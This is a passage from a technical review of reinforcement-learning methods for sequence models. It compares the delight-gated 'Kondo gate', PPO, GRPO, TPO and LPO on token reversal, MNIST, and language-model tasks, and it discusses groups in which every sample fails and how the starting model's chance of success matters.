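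There is some theory for why dropping failures helps a policy that has settled on a mediocre option. Options that are even worse pull the mean reward down, so the mediocre one has a positive advantage and becomes more probable still. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, study a learner with exact gradients that ignores every option with a negative advantage. Near such a policy, they bound the time it takes the best option to catch up, or the policy to leave the neighbourhood, by

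(4M / (Δε)) × log(π(mediocre) / π(best))

where M is the number of options, Δ is the difference in reward between the two options, and ε is the starting probability of everything except the mediocre one. This replaces a time that can be exponential for the ordinary policy gradient. It isn't as short as the logarithm suggests, because ε is in the denominator, so a policy that is ten times more committed to the wrong option has a bound more than ten times longer. In one example with three options worth 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and starting probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%, the ordinary policy gradient needed over 7,000 steps to escape, and the gate escaped much faster.

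### Skipping most of the backward passes

Each training update has two stages. A forward pass gives the probabilities of the sampled tokens, and a backward pass, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, computes how to change the weights. Delight depends only on the forward pass and the reward, so a trainer can calculate it before deciding whether to run the backward pass. In *Does This Gradient Spark Joy?*, Osband uses this in a method called the Kondo gate, after Marie Kondo's rule of keeping only possessions that spark joy.

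The general version keeps each token for the backward pass with probability σ((U × ℓ − λ)/η), so a higher λ means fewer backward passes. He tests two simpler versions on token reversal. One keeps the 3% of tokens with the highest delight in each batch, which is 30 of the 1,000 tokens when H = 10. The other keeps every token with positive delight, so the number it keeps changes as the model improves. The kept tokens get the ordinary policy-gradient update, without extra weighting.

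On MNIST, keeping 3% of the samples nearly matched the full gate and learned faster than the ordinary policy gradient, even counting only forward passes. Osband calculates that if a backward pass takes four times as much computation as a forward pass, the method needs a sixth of the computation to reach 5% error.

He got that figure by counting samples and did not time any runs. A program that only masks out the unwanted tokens still does all the computation, and in a transformer even one kept token requires a backward pass through everything before it. To save time in practice, the software would have to score the samples first and then run the backward pass only on the selected ones.

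### Results on token reversal

Osband's original comparison used H = 10 and M = 2 and averaged over 30 random seeds. It tested the gate against REINFORCE and tuned versions of two other methods, PPO and PMPO. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) limits how far each update can change the probability of a sampled token. PMPO sorts outputs into preferred and dispreferred by advantage and ignores surprisal. The gate learned faster than all three and ended with fewer wrong tokens. In the tuning runs, its regret was below 0.01, compared with about 0.03 for the best PPO setting and 0.08 for the best PMPO setting. The other methods did not catch up even when trained ten times longer.

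All of these regrets are small because every method can solve a problem of this size when it gets partial credit. The differences grew as Osband increased H and M with a fixed training budget. Beyond a certain difficulty, the other methods got much worse, while the gate's performance declined gradually. On logarithmic scales, every method's error followed a roughly straight line as the sequences got longer, which indicates a power law rather than an exponential. This is expected from the token-by-token argument, so the partial credit probably explains the shape of the curve, and the gate its lower position.

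He also tested eight versions of the task, combining the two kinds of partial credit with four targets: copy the input, flip every bit, reverse the input, or reverse and flip it. The gate had the lowest error in all eight, often by a wider margin under sequential credit.

Kaddour ran the same kinds of tests with different training settings and got a less favourable result for the gate. In his version, GRPO and his own method, TPO, compare eight candidates for each next token. TPO turns their scores into a target distribution and trains the policy to match it. The table gives the number of training steps each method needed to get down to 1% wrong tokens on reversal with H = 10 and bag-of-tokens credit:

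| Vocabulary size M | Gate | PPO | GRPO | TPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 199 | 872 | 904 | 58 |
| 4 | 273 | 181 | 141 | 74 |
| 8 | 314 | 191 | 124 | 103 |
| 16 | 393 | 259 | 148 | 102 |

The gate beat PPO and GRPO only for the smallest vocabulary, the one used in Osband's default setting. Under sequential credit, however, on each of the four binary tasks only TPO and the gate reached 1% error within the 1,000-step budget. The gate took 309 to 515 steps and TPO took 159 to 321.

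Part of the disagreement over PPO may come from how often it reuses data. Kaddour lets PPO, GRPO and TPO make several updates from each batch but gives the Kondo gate only one, because the gate diverges with more. Osband's follow-up study of the gate uses each batch for a single update, so PPO's limit on probability changes never takes effect and PPO is identical to the ordinary policy gradient. In both sets of experiments, the gate helps when credit stops at the first error, but its advantage depends on the set-up when every token earns credit.

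### How long a sequence the model can learn

Osband tested the Kondo gate by measuring the longest binary sequence that each method could learn under sequential credit, with 10,000 training steps and up to 30 tokens. The full gate reached a length of about 27, and the version that computes only 3% of the backward passes reached about 29. The ordinary policy gradient, PPO and PMPO solved shorter sequences at every training budget.

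At 100 outputs per step, 10,000 steps produce a million outputs. A model guessing at random would have about a 0.2% chance of getting even one sequence of length 29 completely right among them. Learning at this length would therefore be almost impossible without some credit for outputs that begin correctly.

Osband counts a length as solved once the average reward exceeds 0.75, so a model can pass while still making mistakes. At length 29, a model that gets each token right with probability 0.98 has an average reward of about 0.75 but writes the whole sequence correctly only 56% of the time. The test also stops at length 30, so 29 is close to the highest possible result.

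At larger vocabulary sizes (M up to 30, with H = 10), the fixed 3% budget discarded too many tokens and fell behind, while the version that keeps every token with positive delight stayed close to the full gate. Osband recommends that version when the difficulty of a problem is unknown.

### Rare correct outputs from outside the model

The gate is supposed to make good use of a rare success, and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Policy Gradient under Distributed Friction*, tested this directly. He changed the reward to

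R = κc + (1 − κ) × [1 if every token is correct, otherwise 0]

where c is the share of tokens before the first error. Setting κ = 1 gives ordinary sequential credit. For this test he chose κ = −1, so a perfect output earns 1 and an imperfect one loses c. An output with three correct tokens out of five and then an error scores −0.6, while one that is wrong from the first token scores 0.

Under this reward, a model that guesses at random on five binary tokens earns −0.26 on average when its first token is correct, which is less than it earns when the first token is wrong. Starting correctly becomes the better choice only once the model gets each later token right about 74% of the time. A policy trained to maximize average reward therefore learns to get the first token wrong, and after that it hardly ever produces a correct sequence on its own.

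Osband then replaced one output in a thousand, or about 100 of the run's 100,000 outputs, with a correct one from outside the model. At that rate, only the gate made meaningful progress. PPO and PMPO needed at least about one correct output in a hundred. The gate's main advantage here is that it does not limit an update when the learner gave the token a low probability. PPO's limit and the usual corrections for data from another policy can suppress updates from surprising successes as well as from surprising failures.

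The experiment measures how well a learner uses a success it is given. It doesn't show that the gate can find one, which is usually the harder problem when success is rare.

In a harder version, Osband combined the trap and the rare correct outputs with three problems that occur in large training systems: outputs sampled from older versions of the model, occasional garbage outputs, and a random reward in 1% of cases. After 10,000 steps the gate had solved sequences of up to about 13 tokens, PMPO about 8, PPO about 5 and the ordinary policy gradient about 3.5. A length counted as solved once its average reward reached 0.5, so these figures can't be compared with the 27 and 29 above.

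### Where the gate fails, and whether it scales

The main danger is a bad action whose reward varies a lot, like the $50 slot machine from the previous section. Suppose the policy plays it 1% of the time and expects a reward of about $1. A win then has an advantage of about 49 and a surprisal of 4.6, so the gate opens completely. The less often the policy plays the machine, the more surprising each win is and the more delight it produces.

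Osband tested this on MNIST by adding random noise to the reward whenever the model guessed the digit 0. The gate beat the ordinary policy gradient while the noise had a standard deviation below 1. Near 1 the gate's performance collapsed, while the ordinary method got worse gradually. When every guess had equally noisy rewards, the two methods got worse together, so the problem is noise concentrated on a particular poor choice. Osband suggests clipping large advantages, capping surprisal and inspecting the samples with the highest delight.

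Dropping failures can also discard useful information. Osband notes that a filter for positive delight would remove rare disasters, which may be informative. In the GSM8K experiment by Nie and colleagues, penalising wrong answers helped even in groups with no correct answer, which suggests that losing this information could matter for language models.

Nobody has established that the gate's gains carry over to large models. Osband names scale as the central open question, and his tasks have clear rewards, unlike training on human preferences. Mei and Osband's theoretical guarantees apply when each situation has its own parameters. They also construct a counterexample in which situations share parameters and pull them in different directions, and the gated learner gets stuck at a suboptimal policy. A transformer shares its parameters across all prompts. In their MNIST test, however, a network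 with shared parameters recovered from bad starting points faster with the gate than without it.

Scoring every token also requires the correct sequence, and a developer who has that sequence could train the model to imitate it instead.

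## Token reversal with one reward at the end

Without partial credit, the chance of earning a reward again falls exponentially with sequence length. Kaddour keeps the binary token reversal task, but a trajectory now earns 1 if every token is right and 0 otherwise. The table shows the expected number of successes for an untrained transformer among the 800 trajectories of one update, eight for each of 100 prompts. The last column assumes that the model never improves during a run of 2,000 updates, the length that Kaddour uses.

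| H | Chance that one trajectory succeeds | Expected successes per update | Expected successes in 2,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 in 128 | 6.3 | 12,500 |
| 8 | 1 in 256 | 3.1 | 6,250 |
| 9 | 1 in 512 | 1.6 | 3,125 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 0.8 | 1,560 |
| 20 | about 1 in 1.05 million | one per 1,300 updates | 1.5 |
| 30 | about 1 in 1.07 billion | one per 1.3 million updates | 0.0015 |

A similar transformer trained with sequential credit learned sequences of up to about 29 tokens from a million outputs. With a single reward at the end, 1.6 million outputs would contain one or two correct sequences of length 20 and almost certainly none of length 30.

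The model can still learn to reverse ten tokens because all prompts share one rule. A success on one prompt strengthens the habit of copying from the right position, which helps on every other prompt. Learning speeds up once it starts: if the chance of a correct token rises from 50% to 60%, the expected number of successes per update at H = 10 rises from 0.8 to 4.8, and at 70% it is 23. With longer sequences, the difficulty is getting the first successes. To average one success per update from 800 trajectories, the model needs a per-token accuracy of 51% at H = 10, 72% at H = 20 and 80% at H = 30, and it can reach that accuracy only by learning from successes.

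### Groups in which every trajectory fails

At H = 8, one trajectory in 256 succeeds at the start of training, so a group of 32 contains no success with probability (255/256)^32, or 88%. Kaddour measured roughly 90% in runs with 256 prompts and groups of 32. Of the 8,192 trajectories sampled for the first update, only those in about 30 groups provide a learning signal.

When every trajectory in a group fails, each reward equals the group's mean, so GRPO gives every trajectory an advantage of zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations either add a tiny constant to it before dividing or set the advantages to zero directly. The same problem occurs when every trajectory succeeds. If the model solves a prompt with probability p, a group of K trajectories has identical rewards with probability p^K + (1 − p)^K (Koyluoglu, *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, 2026).

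The signal stays substantial as successes become rarer, then drops to zero when there are none. Koyluoglu proves that the total size of a group's advantages is proportional to the standard deviation of its rewards. For a group of eight, the total reaches its maximum of about 7.5 when four trajectories succeed. It is still about 4.9, or about two thirds of the maximum, when one succeeds, and 0 when none does.

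Groups with identical rewards are also common in real training. Koyluoglu sampled eight answers to each of 37,970 mathematics problems from Alibaba's small language model Qwen3-1.7B before any reinforcement learning. For 51.4% of the problems, the answers were all right or all wrong. In *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that 28% to 45% of groups had identical rewards during mathematics training of models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) calculates a rate of 85% at the worst point of training.

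These rates also correlate with how well training goes. In a study by He and colleagues, the rate early in training explained 62% of the variation in final accuracy across 245 runs. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared two versions of GRPO at several checkpoints and found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems with no correct answer and relative performance. Neither figure shows that wasted groups cause poor results, since a weaker model fails on more problems anyway.

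A group in which every sample fails can still affect the weights if the trainer reuses its data. Sampling takes a lot of compute, so trainers often make several passes over each batch, and Kaddour uses four for GRPO. His version also penalises the policy for drifting from the snapshot that produced the batch, whereas the original GRPO used a fixed reference model. During the first pass the policy is identical to the snapshot, so the penalty has no gradient. The few groups with a success then change the shared weights, which also changes the policy's behaviour on the all-fail prompts. From the second pass on, the penalty pulls the policy back toward the snapshot on those prompts. This limits the side effects of learning from a few groups, but it gives no information about the right answer.

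### Target Policy Optimization

Kaddour's proposed method, TPO, changes what happens after the model has sampled and scored a group of outputs. It first calculates how probability should be divided among them, then trains the policy to match that division.

The scores go through the same standardisation as in GRPO. For scores s₁ to s_K with mean m and standard deviation σ,

u_i = (s_i − m)/σ

and every u_i is 0 if all the scores are equal. Next comes each output's share of the group, p_i, which is its probability under the policy divided by the sum of the K outputs' probabilities. TPO multiplies each old share by an exponential of the score and rescales so that the results add up to 1:

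q_i = p_i^old × exp(u_i/η) / Σ_j p_j^old × exp(u_j/η)

The shares q_i form the target distribution. The policy learns to match it by minimising the cross-entropy, −Σ q_i log p_i, while the target stays fixed. The temperature η is 1 in all the main experiments.

We can see how large the changes are in the group of four outputs from the opening section, where only 1 0 1 is correct. Suppose the policy gives all four the same probability.

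| Sampled output | Reward | Standardised score | Old share | Target share | First push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 0 1 | 1 | +1.73 | 0.25 | 0.77 | +0.52 |
| 1 0 0 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.25 | 0.08 | −0.17 |
| 0 1 1 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.25 | 0.08 | −0.17 |
| 0 1 0 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.25 | 0.08 | −0.17 |

TPO pushes each output by q_i − p_i, the gap between its target share and its current share. When the old shares are equal, TPO starts in the same direction as GRPO, and both push the success up three times as hard as they push each failure down. As the success's share grows towards 0.77, TPO's push shrinks, and it reaches zero when the shares match the target. GRPO's advantage of +1.73 stays the same on every pass, so only clipping or the penalty limits how far the policy moves.

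Among all ways of dividing probability over the group, the target maximises the average score minus η times the KL divergence (a measure of how far one distribution is from another) from the old shares. TPO therefore builds the limit on drift into the target. Reweighting samples and then fitting a policy to them dates back to Dayan and Hinton in 1997, but several later versions needed a second network to estimate values. With a small group of scored outputs, a program can compute the target directly, without one.

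When every sample in a group fails, every u_i is 0, so the target equals the old shares and the first pass has no effect. On later passes, the fixed target pulls the policy back towards the snapshot, as GRPO's penalty does.

### The weight of a hard prompt

The two methods also divide their effort differently between easy and hard prompts. Kaddour works this out for a choice among ten options with one correct answer, using exact averages instead of samples. All the methods push the logits in the same direction for a given prompt and differ only in how hard they push. With p as the probability of the correct option, the weights are:

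- supervised cross-entropy: 1
- TPO: 27p / (1 + 27p), approximately
- GRPO: √(p / (1 − p))
- Osband's gate: p / (1 + p)

The weights in the bandit section multiplied the log-odds instead of the logits, so the weights in this section have to be multiplied by 1 − p before the two sets can be compared. The 27 comes from standardising one success among ten options, which multiplies the odds of the correct option by about 28.

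| p | Cross-entropy | TPO | GRPO | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.96 | 3.00 | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.026 | 0.032 | 0.001 |

GRPO gives the prompt at p = 0.9 nine times the weight of the one at p = 0.1, and the gate gives it five times the weight. TPO gives the two almost equal weight. But TPO's weight also shrinks in proportion to p once p is small, and below about p = 0.0015 it is lower than GRPO's. An untrained model's chance of reversing ten binary tokens is 0.001, so the formula gives TPO no advantage at the start of training.

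The calculation also assumes that all ten options receive a score, so the correct one is always in the group. When outputs are sampled instead, a group of eight contains no success 43% of the time at p = 0.1, and then neither method learns anything from the scores.

Giving hard prompts nearly equal weight can waste effort too. In *Planning to Learn*, Osband considers one example at even odds alongside M examples too hard to fix in the remaining training. With cross-entropy, at most 1/(M + 1) of the effort goes to the one example that training could still fix. TPO carries part of this risk because it weights moderately hard prompts almost as much as cross-entropy does.

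Kaddour tested the weighting on 100 separate ten-way choices, again with exact averages. Cross-entropy learned fastest. GRPO and the gate improved slightly faster than TPO at first, but TPO then overtook both.

Kaddour also ran TPO on the MNIST test with one guess per image. Its final error was 2.9%, against 5.3% for the ordinary policy gradient, and it reached 5% error after 1,600 updates, compared with 2,200 for the gate. A version that kept the standardised scores but replaced the target with ordinary policy-gradient weights ended at 7.2%. Kaddour attributes TPO's advantage to how it learns from wrong guesses. After a wrong guess, TPO lowers the probability of that label and shares it out among the others, while the policy gradient on average only raises the probability of the right label and lowers the rest. The benefit was largest on images where the model confused the right digit with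 one particular wrong one.

### Errors for sequences of seven to ten tokens

Kaddour compares the methods on terminal-reward reversal under two rules, because TPO and GRPO sample eight trajectories per prompt while PPO and the gate sample one. Under prompt matching, every method gets 100 prompts per update, so PPO and the gate get an eighth as many trajectories. Under interaction matching, every method gets 800 trajectories per update, which PPO and the gate spread over 800 prompts. The table gives the percentage of sequences with any mistake at the end of training. A dash means an error above 95%, which Kaddour counts as no meaningful learning.

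| Matched by | H | TPO | GRPO | GRPO without penalty | PPO | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 7 | 6.9 | 14.5 | 66.6 | 12.0 | 33.8 |
| Prompts | 8 | 8.6 | 27.6 | 92.5 | 26.3 | 58.8 |
| Prompts | 9 | 6.1 | 30.0 | – | 90.6 | – |
| Prompts | 10 | 7.4 | 50.4 | – | – | – |
| Interactions | 7 | 1.8 | 9.6 | 78.1 | 38.6 | 47.7 |
| Interactions | 8 | 2.8 | 23.2 | 83.8 | 62.1 | 69.4 |
| Interactions | 9 | 5.3 | 36.2 | – | 66.2 | – |
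| Interactions | 10 | 19.0 | 48.7 | – | – | – |

TPO has the lowest error in every row. The other methods get worse quickly as the sequence grows, and at ten tokens only TPO and GRPO learn anything. The gate, which solved much longer sequences under partial credit, fails at nine tokens or more. Giving PPO and the gate eight times as many trajectories did not help consistently. PPO's error at seven tokens rose from 12.0% to 38.6%, perhaps because Kaddour also raised its learning rate by a factor of √8.

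Without the penalty, GRPO's error at seven tokens is 66.6% instead of 14.5%, and it increases during training.

The results also vary a lot between runs. TPO and GRPO sample 100 groups of eight under both rules, so each method's error should be about the same in both comparisons, but TPO's error at ten tokens is 7.4% in one and 19.0% in the other. At H = 10, Kaddour averages 20 runs, and a single run that never starts learning would add about five points to the average error. The gap between TPO and GRPO at ten tokens is too large for this variation to explain, but differences of five or ten points mean little.

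Kaddour removed TPO's components one at a time to see which ones it needs. Removing the old shares from the target, so that it depended only on the scores, raised the error at ten tokens from 7.4% to over 99%. Keeping the scores but returning to policy-gradient weights also raised it to over 99%. TPO seems to need both the target and its anchor to the old policy.

### Larger groups and repeated passes

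Larger groups contain a success more often. Kaddour varied the group size K at H = 8 and averaged 30 runs per setting. When a group has one success, TPO's target multiplies the odds of that success against each failure by exp(K/√(K − 1)), which follows from the standardisation formula. The third column of the table below gives this factor.

| Group size K | All-fail groups at the start | Odds factor for a single success | TPO error | GRPO error |
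|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98% | 10 | 8.9% | 19.4% |
| 8 | 97% | 21 | 5.2% | 19.8% |
| 16 | 94% | 62 | 5.1% | 9.2% |
| 32 | 88% | 313 | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| 64 | 78% | about 3,200 | 0.36% | 5.6% |

Both methods improve with larger groups, though GRPO improves less steadily. The cause is unclear from the sweep because, as Kaddour points out, group size changes two things at once. A larger group is more likely to contain a success, and it also produces a much sharper update when it does. Sampling sixteen times as many trajectories per prompt also takes much more compute.

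At K = 32 the methods' errors are 2.6% and 4.4%, a far smaller gap than in the comparison of sequence lengths. The same nominal setting gave different errors elsewhere in the study. TPO had an error of 0.05% and GRPO 6.3% in the experiments on deleting groups, and GRPO levelled off at 12.7% in the runs that Kaddour used to record gradients. A few runs that never start to improve could account for much of these differences.

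The number of passes over each batch changes GRPO's result even more than the group size does. With K = 32, its error was:

| Passes per batch | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO error | 4.3% | 37.6% | 6.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |

TPO's error stayed below 2.3% at every setting and was close to zero with one pass and with four. GRPO can therefore come near TPO on this task with the right number of passes, and TPO's practical advantage is partly that it doesn't require searching for that number. Extra passes mainly made TPO learn faster. After 400 updates, its error was 0.2% with four passes and 1.1% with one. Extra passes made the gate worse, since nothing in it limits how far the policy moves. On a copying task with one reward at the end, its final error was 2.0% with one pass per batch and 48.3% with four.

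The gradient measurements are consistent with TPO stopping once it reaches its target. TPO's gradient rose sharply while the model was learning, then fell to almost zero around update 300. GRPO's gradient stayed large after its error stopped falling, so its policy kept changing without improving.

### Deleting the groups that carry no signal

Groups with identical rewards have zero advantage, but removing them can still increase the error. When Kaddour set the whole loss of such groups to zero, including the drift penalty, in GRPO at H = 8 and K = 32, the final error rose from 6.3% to 29.7%.

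Because the advantages were already zero, the deletion removes only the penalty. At the start of training, it removes the penalty from about 226 of the 256 groups. The remaining 30 then update the shared weights with much less penalty to keep the policy from changing on other prompts. The deletion also applies to groups in which every trajectory succeeds. Once the model solves a prompt 98% of the time, about half of its groups of 32 are entirely correct, so the deletion removes the penalty from prompts the model has already learned. Either effect could explain the damage. Neither can occur with a single pass per batch, because the penalty has no gradient on the first pass.

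The finding does not mean that avoiding such groups is always harmful. DAPO, an open-source training system from 2025, also drops groups with identical rewards, but it keeps sampling until it has a full batch of groups with mixed rewards, so each update uses many informative groups instead of a few. Generating the discarded samples takes extra computation. In Koyluoglu's mathematics experiments, to reach the same accuracy, DAPO generated 2.1 times as many trajectories as a method that predicts which problems will give mixed results before sampling any answers. That method sorts problems into nine bins by how often the untrained model solves them, then samples mostly from the bins that currently produce mixed groups. Its accuracy gain from training was about 32% larger than the gain from choosing problems at random.

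Neither approach helps much when every prompt is equally hard. At H = 10, an untrained model gets a success in about one of every 128 groups of eight trajectories, so filling a batch with 100 useful groups would take about 100,000 trajectories. Prediction would not help choose among prompts of the same length. Koyluoglu notes that no choice of prompts can create a gradient where p = 0.

He and colleagues try to get an update from the all-fail groups themselves. They include invented rewards when calculating the group's mean and standard deviation, but the model learns only from the real outputs. In an all-fail group the invented rewards lie between 0 and 0.1, so every real output falls below the mean. With eight real outputs and eight invented rewards spaced evenly up to 0.1, each real output gets an advantage of about −0.81, so standardisation turns tiny rewards into a substantial push away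 from everything the model sampled.

Their method gained 4 to 6 percentage points over GRPO on mathematics problems, across models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The GSM8K result of Nie and colleagues is consistent with this. Penalising every wrong answer is less promising for token reversal, because eight of the 1,023 wrong sequences give very little information about which sequence is right. Lowering their probabilities would mostly move the policy at random.

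### Tests on language models

Kaddour also compared TPO with GRPO on the language models Qwen3-1.7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Both methods used 16 trajectories per prompt. The tasks were GSM8K, graph coloring (giving each node of a network a color so that no connected nodes match), and Knights and Knaves, a logic puzzle about who is telling the truth.

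On GSM8K, TPO reached 50% accuracy about ten updates earlier than GRPO on Qwen3-1.7B, but both ended at about 85% to 87%. The difference was much bigger on graph coloring. GRPO's average score on Qwen3-1.7B stayed near zero for 300 updates, while TPO's reached about 0.96. On the DeepSeek model, both methods learned, and TPO finished at about 0.96 and GRPO at about 0.81. Knights and Knaves showed the same pattern.

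GRPO probably failed on graph coloring because it made poor use of the successes it sampled, not because it found none. Like GRPO, TPO makes no update when all the scores in a group are equal, so for TPO to learn, the model must have been producing some outputs that scored higher than others. Both runs began with the same model, so GRPO would have sampled similar outputs at first.

The drift penalty may partly explain why GRPO did not learn graph coloring. In the token reversal experiments, GRPO collapsed without it. For the language models, Kaddour lists a drift penalty only for GSM8K, the one task on which the two methods finished level. If the graph coloring runs had no penalty, a better-tuned GRPO might have learned. The scores on the two puzzle tasks are also averages over training problems, not held-out ones.

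### Similar methods from other teams

Kaddour developed TPO and ran these tests himself. He has published the code, including the terminal-reward version of token reversal, so other researchers can check the small experiments with little compute. The closest thing to an independent test is *Listwise Policy Optimization* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Tsinghua University and Tencent. It describes TPO as contemporaneous work and uses almost the same method, building a target distribution over each group and fitting the policy to it.

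Their analysis helps explain why TPO and GRPO differ mainly on later passes. They prove that the first GRPO step is also a step towards a target distribution of this kind. The match is exact only while the policy is identical to the snapshot, and the error grows as the policy moves away from it. Fitting the target explicitly avoids that error.

They tested their method, LPO, on logic, mathematics, programming and geometry problems, with models from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. For each of three existing methods, including GRPO, they built an LPO version with the same target, so that only the fitting step differed. The version that uses the same cross-entropy fit as TPO had higher average accuracy in 13 of 15 comparisons. In all 15, it was more likely to succeed in at least one of several attempts. The advantage was largest with small groups. As in Kaddour's experiments, results were much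 worse when they removed the comparison within the group and imitated the outputs in proportion to their target weights.

LPO and TPO calculate each output's share differently, which could matter for long outputs. TPO's shares depend on the total probability of each output. In reversal with an untrained model, all sequences are about equally likely, so the shares start out nearly equal. But two long solutions from a language model can differ enormously in total probability, if only because one is longer. In a group of 16 with one success, TPO's target multiplies the odds of the success by 62. If the success is 10,000 times less likely than one of the failures, its target share remains below 1%. Qu and colleagues instead base LPO's shares on how much each output's probability has changed since sampling, averaged over its tokens, so every output starts with an equal share. Kaddour's language-model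 results suggest that TPO can still work at the lengths he tested, but neither he nor Qu's team has compared the two definitions directly.

*Unified Trajectory Matching Policy Optimization* (2026) applies the same combination of standardised rewards and a target distribution over a group to image generation and robot control. None of these tests uses token reversal, so the figures for seven to ten tokens still come from one researcher.

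### Beyond ten tokens

Kaddour's length sweep ends at ten tokens. He notes that TPO can only redistribute probability among the outputs it receives, and that a group of uniformly poor outputs produces an uninformative target. Standardisation can also turn a meaningless difference into a large update, because a group in which one output scores 0.001 and the others 0 produces the same target as one with scores of 1 and 0.

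At 20 tokens, every target would equal the old policy until the first success, so TPO would not change the weights for about 1,300 updates on average. When a success appeared, it would get about three quarters of the target probability in its group of eight. That would strongly reinforce one sequence for one prompt, but the model needs a per-token accuracy of 72% before it averages one success per update.

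Sampling more trajectories allows only slightly longer sequences. Going from groups of 8 to groups of 64 makes a success about eight times as likely in each group, which offsets the lower chance of success from three extra binary tokens. With 16 possible tokens at each position, the larger group doesn't offset even one extra token.

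## A target sentence and a competition problem: the starting model's chance of success

The transformer in the token reversal experiments starts from random weights, so sequence length and vocabulary size determine its initial chance of success. A pretrained language model starts with the probabilities its earlier training gave it, so the same sentence can be likely for one model and practically impossible for another. Clay and colleagues varied this initial chance while keeping the task and the reward the same.

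### One film quotation

The task was to produce, without punctuation, a well-known 14-word film line comparing life to a box of chocolates. Clay and colleagues made two altered copies of each of four Qwen models, which had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the first copy on a mixture in which one example in five was the target line and the rest were other film quotations. This raised the line's probability without making the model forget everything else. They trained the second copy to increase the loss on the line, until the model almost never produced it.

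All the models then went through reinforcement learning with terminal reward. An output that contained the exact line received a reward of 1, minus up to 0.5 for extra text around it. Any other output received 0. The table gives the percentage of 10,000 samples that contained the line, before and after training.

| Model | Raised copy | Unaltered model | Suppressed copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8 → 100.0 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
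| Qwen2-7B | 28.75 → 99.6 | 3.52 → 99.9 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.04 → 98.7 | 0.48 → 10.0 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 7.96 → 92.5 | 0.31 → 0.71 | 0.00 → 0.00 |

Every model that started with at least an 8% chance of producing the line ended above 90%. Size did not make up for a low starting chance. The unaltered 8-billion-parameter model never produced the line, while the smallest model learned it once fine-tuning had raised its chance to 8%.

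The probabilities in the middle column are closer together when expressed per word. Spread evenly over 14 words, a 3.52% chance is a probability of 0.79 per word, 0.48% is 0.68 and 0.31% is 0.66. The real probabilities are surely uneven, since a model that has begun a famous line tends to finish it. Still, the per-word difference was modest between a run that ended at 99.9% and one that ended at 0.7%.

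### Why there seems to be a threshold

Clay and colleagues describe a strict threshold for terminal reward, somewhere between 0.5% and 3.5%. The arithmetic of sampling contains no such threshold, only a longer wait for each success as the starting chance falls. Suppose that a trainer samples 64 outputs per step and the policy has not yet changed:

| Starting chance | Expected successes per step | Steps per success |
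|---|---|---|
| 3.52% | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| 0.48% | 0.31 | 3.3 |
| 0.31% | 0.20 | 5 |
| 0.03% | 0.02 | 52 |

The last row is included because a model that scores 0% may still have a small chance of success. A model with a 0.03% chance per sample would have about a 5% probability of producing no successes in 10,000 samples.

As in token reversal, learning speeds up once successes arrive. Qwen2-7B's reward plateaued for about 40 steps, then climbed quickly to the maximum. If every run has the same length, a model whose plateau lasts slightly longer than the run appears to have failed. Clay and colleagues say that Qwen3-1.7B failed entirely, but its chance of success had grown twentyfold by the end of the run, to 10%.

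The penalty for drifting from the starting model does not explain the low scores either. When the objective is reward divided by a constant c, minus the KL divergence from the starting model, the best policy multiplies the odds of a rewarded output by e^(1/c). Qwen2-7B's odds grew by a factor of about 27,000. With the same c, an optimal policy would have raised both smaller models' success rates to about 99%, so their training ended, or their learning stalled, well before they reached that optimum.

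Learning can also succeed from lower starting success rates than these. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) trained small models on a synthetic task with two operations on five-digit strings, rotating the string one place to the left and adding 3 to its first digit. Each problem required a sequence of two to four operations, and only fully correct working earned a reward. Models that began at 0.1%, 0.3% and 0.5% reached 23%, 17% and 40%, respectively, after 150 GRPO updates. As in token reversal, but unlike with the film line, many prompts shared the same rule.

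Of the nine models that began at 0%, eight stayed there, including two that could perform each operation almost perfectly on its own but had never combined them. The ninth, Google's Gemma-3-1B, rose to 48% with the same training. Qu found that before reinforcement learning, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 attempts each. That success rate, roughly one in 20,000, was enough for the model to learn from but too low to detect reliably with the 9,600 test samples.

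### One competition problem

Clay and colleagues repeated the design with a problem from the 2025 AIME. The task is to count the integer pairs (x, y), with x and y each from −100 to 100, that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y). The first factor is zero for 67 pairs and the second for 51, and both counts include (0, 0), so the answer is 67 + 51 − 1 = 117.

They used one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, again in raised, unaltered and suppressed versions. The percentages of correct answers come from 128 samples each:

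| Version | Before | After terminal reward | After partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised | 26.6 | 85.9 | 86.7 |
| Unaltered | 3.92 | 10.2 | 92.2 |
| Suppressed | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With terminal reward, the unaltered model went from about 5 correct answers in 128 to 13, a difference that chance alone could almost explain. Yet Qwen2-7B had learned the film line to 99.9% from a slightly lower starting chance of success, so something besides the starting chance must matter. One likely factor is that every success on the film line contains the same 14 words, so each success reinforces the same sequence, while two correct solutions to an algebra problem may share little except the answer.

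### What partial credit added

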